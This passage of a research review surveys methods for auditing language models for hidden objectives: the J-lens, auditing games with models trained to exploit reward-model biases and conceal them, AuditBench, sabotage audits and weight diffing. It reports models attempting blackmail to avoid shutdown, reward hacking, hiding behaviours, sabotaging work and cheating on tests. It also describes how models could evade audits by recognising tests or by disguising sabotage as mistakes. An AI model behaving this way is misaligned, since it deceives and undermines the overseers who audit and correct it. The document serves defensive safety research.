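An objective might not show up in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour might become automatic if training reinforced it enough, and they don't claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. Their lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". They have extensions for longer phrases, but these are less reliable or need more computation. They also can't make sense of some readouts or predict which new tasks will need the J-space.

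The readout also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Just before the model responded, the readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion, but the same words could appear when a model has recognised a temptation and is about to refuse. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario.

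The readout also contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions corresponding to these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is good evidence that recognising the test had been holding back some bad behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the model's objective, because the model still refused in most runs, and the 13 attempts could come from a lasting aim of self-preservation or from a tendency to act out a familiar kind of story.

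### A random sample or a chosen direction

The J-space makes up at most a tenth of the activity, but it is a very different sample from a random tenth of the units. Suppose that a concept's direction is spread evenly over 4,000 units, each with independent noise of equal strength. An observer records every unit and uses the best weighted sum to judge whether the concept is present. If the signal in that sum is three times the typical size of the noise, and the concept is present half the time, she will be wrong in about 7% of cases. If she records only a random 400 units, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 0.95, and she will be wrong in about 32% of cases.

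One chosen direction therefore beats 400 random units. But computing it takes the activity of all 4,000, so it reduces the amount to interpret without reducing the amount to record. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, stress that the J-space has no units of its own. It uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing, so no selection of units would isolate it. Dehaene and colleagues think brains probably evolved dedicated cells for this role, in which case well-placed electrodes could isolate the brain's workspace.

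She also needs a good rule for choosing directions. Choosing those with the most variance works badly here because it favours the other 90% of the activity. Choosing those that best predict the output isn't a good rule either. The tuned lens, an older method, fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's next token. It predicts that token better than the J-lens does, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as removing a tuned-lens direction.

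The J-lens does better because it measures causal effects, which requires the model's weights and the ability to compute derivatives through the whole network. An experimenter studying a brain has neither and would have to estimate the same effects by stimulating cells. Using the J-lens also means assuming that what matters is what the model is disposed to put into words. An objective that the model can pursue without words could lie entirely in the directions the J-lens ignores.

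### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how to respond to this partial coverage. Engels and colleagues describe an ambitious programme of understanding networks from the bottom up, by breaking them into programs and the variables those programs use. Google DeepMind's team, which had released the Gemma autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied, cut back its autoencoder research in March 2025 after its disappointing results with probes. In December it set out a "pragmatic" approach of starting from a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task with a checkable answer, and trying the simplest method first.

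The case for partial measurement is strong when the question is specific. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests can measure how many a probe misses without knowing what the rest of the network is doing. Trying to understand the whole network has no obvious end point. Even a small circuit can be too hard to find in the worst case, and larger dictionaries leave part of the error unreduced, which suggests that scaling up current methods won't be enough to explain the whole network.

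Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued the same month that the ambitious programme was still viable, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues also think autoencoders could be improved, perhaps by adding a separate channel for the dense activity that a sparse dictionary handles badly.

The J-lens offers some support to both sides. It suits the pragmatists because it takes little compute and doesn't require a full decomposition, and because researchers have used it to find hidden reasoning steps that they then confirmed with interventions. But nobody can yet predict which behaviours bypass the J-space, and doing so would require understanding much more of the mechanism.

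The disagreement about how much current tools can read matters most when a search for a model's objectives finds nothing. A developer who suspects a particular objective can build a model that has it and measure how often her tool detects it. But to rule out objectives that nobody has suggested, she has to know what the tool would miss, and a high detection rate on known objectives doesn't show that.

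## Language models with planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a language model to pursue an objective, and others who don't know the objective try to identify it.

### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit mistakes in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. They then used the model in an auditing game with four teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and repeat it, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

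The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The documents describe an Oxford study in which reward models favoured recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Reward models also supposedly favour film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places, and a country's population in brackets. Next, the researchers trained the model to act on most of the biases. Finally, they trained it not to disclose what it was doing.

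In the replication, the second stage covered 46 biases and left out five. Afterwards the model also acted more often on those five, although it had only read about them. Learning 46 separate habits shouldn't have had this effect, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to do what reward models favour, which is an objective in the sense of a trained-in tendency. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised less well than one that learned from pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

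The model's behaviour still fits more than one objective, just as a foraging mouse's behaviour fits many rewards. The model may favour whatever would score well, or whatever the documents list. To tell these apart, an auditor could tell the model that newer reward models penalise chocolate and then ask for a recipe. A model that favours high scores should leave chocolate out, while one that follows the list should keep adding it.

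### From a feature to a hypothesis

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of many planted behaviours. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that even tens of hours of work by researchers did not guarantee success.

Some of the evidence was available in the model's text. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. At that rate, an auditor who reads 20 samples has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one that reveals something. Neither technique worked on the finished replication, so their success depends a lot on the details of the training.

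The replication also shows how a feature inside the model can point to the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained without the planted documents. They ran the altered model on many prompts, added up each feature's activity at the marker that opens the model's reply, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was also active wherever the model acted on a bias, for example at a needless decimal place, a film recommendation or a reminder to vote. These behaviors have nothing obvious in common, so an auditor would want to know why the same feature is active during all of them.

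On ordinary text in the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to scientific and technical content, such as chemistry terms, and sometimes to text about machine learning, so these examples are a poor guide to what it represents. The planted documents are much more informative because the feature is active on mentions of the Oxford study and on descriptions of the biases. An auditor who sees this can guess that the model's odd habits come from something it read about reward models.

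That chain depends mostly on the documents. Without them, the auditor has only a feature that connects decimal places, films and chemistry. The documents contain a written list of the biases, which she might find by searching the training data for film recommendations, without recording any activity. Marks and colleagues' own interpretability audit depended on the training data in another way, because its sparse autoencoder had been trained on the planted documents.

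Sheshadri and colleagues also knew the objective when they picked out this feature, and they are unsure whether finding it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. The evidence is also correlational. Researchers could test whether the objective depends on the feature by suppressing it and checking whether the model stops acting on the five untrained biases.

### Automated investigators

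Human auditors are scarce, and each can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic described an AI agent that investigates models by chatting with them, searching their training data and inspecting their features. In one example, the agent suspected from a model's features that it recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed this.

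A single agent found the objective of the model from Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. They also lost track of their findings during long investigations, in ways that a human wouldn't. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

This gain is smaller than it sounds, because four independent runs would achieve it if the pooling step always recognised a correct answer ($1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$). If a larger pool does no better, its runs must be repeating each other's mistakes, or the pooling step must be missing correct answers.

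Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. This fits the replication, where the feature made sense only alongside the documents. The success rates may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

### Fifty-six models

We can't tell from one game which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours with four training recipes each. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Most of the behaviours are narrower than the objective in Marks and colleagues' game, and several are habits rather than aims. The version that steers conversations to make users attached to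 it is closer to having an objective.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. All of them also received either lighter or stronger training to resist disclosing the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. It did 896 runs in each configuration, 16 per model. At the end of a run it listed ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them captured it.

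The tools fall into three groups:

- Black-box tools need no access to the model's internals. The agent could write the first words of the target's reply, have the target write the user's message, or have it continue raw text outside a conversation. It could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated program that tests models in many scenarios.
- Scaffolded black-box tools automate the first three of these. A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results together.
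- White-box tools read or change the target's activity. They include a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which turns activity in a middle layer into likely next words), and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe activity in plain language. Two more add a steering vector to the target's activity, one of them meant to make it more honest.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
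|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded reply openings | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools were the activation oracle and the other steering vector, each of which beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on average. The benefit of white-box tools differed greatly between training recipes. On models trained on documents and given the lighter resistance training, access to a white-box tool raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations, with the same resistance training, it changed the rate by less than one percentage point. After the stronger resistance training, white-box tools made the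 agent slightly worse on both kinds of model.

The black-box tools' lead also comes mainly from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with the lighter resistance training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall figure was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models were trained to continue raw text about their own behaviour, so the tool may be recovering some of that training data.

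The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger resistance training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

A run can count as successful in these figures even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and a developer would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the suite has a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an unaltered model.

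### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output without an agent, by asking a language model whether the output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The simplest cause is that the agent doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

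Other tools drew the agent away from better strategies. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target roughly a third as often as an agent with only chat did, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

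The investigating agent sometimes had good evidence but didn't think of the right hypothesis. One model writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery.

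Features worked much better when the topic alone was enough of a clue. One of the document-trained models argues against proposed AI regulations. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with only chat, and in eight when it had features about AI governance and criticism of governments to follow up. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

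A stronger investigator would probably close part of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. But it would not help where a tool's output is equally compatible with several objectives. For example, a feature for programming contests fits both a model that cheats on tests and one that has just seen a lot of contest problems.

### A human reading the transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to evade an audit. They also included two variants without the sabotage training.

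An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations based on about 700 scenarios. A researcher who didn't know which of the five variants were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results, and he classified all five correctly. Flipping a coin for each variant would get all five right one time in 32. He put the probability of being a saboteur at over 97% for the actual saboteurs and less than 50% for the others.

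The agent's own report identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. When the agent assessed individual conversations, its scores and summaries were almost always right about the other two, but that evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of these scores and summaries. If 1% of a model's conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.08. The two innocent variants already behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so a rise that small would be impossible to notice. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

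This is good evidence that such an audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, even if it does so rarely. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single conversation would reveal the sabotage. A model that recognises the test and behaves well during it could also escape detection. Internal measurements might help the auditor more in both of these cases, but this audit relied on the models' actions and written reasoning.

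### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has both the altered model and the original can compare their weights directly. For each weight matrix, she takes the difference and splits it into a sum of simple parts, a step known as singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{altered}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

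Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds another pattern $u_i$ to the layer's output, with strength $\sigma_i$. A change of this form can link a topic to a response. For example, if $v_1$ is a pattern for AI policy and $u_1$ is a pattern for scepticism, the first part makes the model more sceptical whenever AI policy comes up.

In 2026, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reported that keeping only the first part isolates many planted behaviours. This did substantially better than earlier methods on the document-trained models from *AuditBench*, but was close to the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

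One part can plausibly hold a whole behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes 4,760 planted changes, each limited to a single part per matrix. In one example, the model brings up American basketball if and only if the user's message starts with a certain code, so the single part has to hold both the topic and its trigger.

Some of the concentration also comes from how researchers plant behaviours. To save computation, Sheshadri and colleagues used a training method that limits the planted change to 64 parts per matrix, out of the thousands a full change could have. The method therefore guarantees the compact difference that an auditor might look for in these models, although narrowing 64 parts to one is still a real finding.

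The largest part of a change may not be the most important, just as the first principal component of neural activity may not matter most to behaviour. The training conversations in *AuditBench* came from a Claude model, so training on them probably also shifted Llama towards Claude's general style. If that shift is larger than the one from the planted behaviour, the largest part of the change will mostly reflect style. This could explain the poor results on the conversation-trained models, though nobody seems to have tested it.

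*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested another method based on the same decomposition on models that might contain a backdoor, meaning a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The method scored 0.456, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Decomposing a change that an auditor already suspects may therefore be much easier than using the decomposition to tell which changes are harmful.

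*Model Diffing* also compared the models' outputs, which worked about as well as comparing their weights. It exaggerated the differences between the altered model's word probabilities and a reference model's, which brought out words that the altered model would rarely write on its own. The method also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. *Diff Mining* similarly compares the two models' word predictions, on a fixed set of texts.

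### Would an unplanted objective be harder to find?

All of these tests use objectives that researchers planted, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may make them easier to find. Minder and colleagues had shown that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. An objective that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

Comparing two models by subtraction is useful when they differ in little except the planted behaviour. If an objective develops gradually while a model is also learning to write code, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, no version of the model lacks only the objective. Subtracting an earlier version then leaves the objective mixed with the other changes.

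Searching the training data would also be less useful if the objective had developed from millions of small rewards. The planted documents describe the behaviour explicitly, but an objective learned from rewards might not appear in any document, and the auditor would have to infer it from what the rewards had in common.

Planting can also leave accidental traces. In an early version of *AuditBench*, an error in the data for the stronger resistance training taught models to continue past the end of their reply and write the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues found this flaw in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models with that training. An auditor could have used it to distinguish many of the altered models from ordinary ones without learning anything about their planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated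 the experiments.

Objectives that arise from ordinary training may be easier to find than planted ones. An objective reinforced over millions of examples may affect many kinds of behaviour, which gives an auditor more chances to notice it than a quirk that appears only when someone mentions Anthropic. It also need not come with training in concealment, which is part of what makes planted objectives hard to find. Anthropic's automated agents noticed behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as its tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

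*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its method trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have a hidden tendency towards it. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B. The study also applies it to two tendencies that arose in ordinary training, one model's apparent distress in long conversations and another's false claims to have run code. At least one method therefore isn't confined to planted behaviours. But the auditor has to name the behaviour before training towards it, and researchers already knew about both of these tendencies.

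In *AuditBench*, models trained on examples of a behaviour are harder to audit than models trained on descriptions of it. Ordinary training is more like training on examples, so audits succeed less often as planting becomes less artificial. This trend is the best available guide to how often an audit would miss an objective that nobody planted.

The size of that fall affects how much a developer can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose she thinks her model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and her audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 87% of hidden objectives, roughly the best rate for any group of models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers her estimate to about 1.5%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest group, her estimate falls only to 8%. She doesn't know which detection rate is closer to the rate for objectives that nobody planted.
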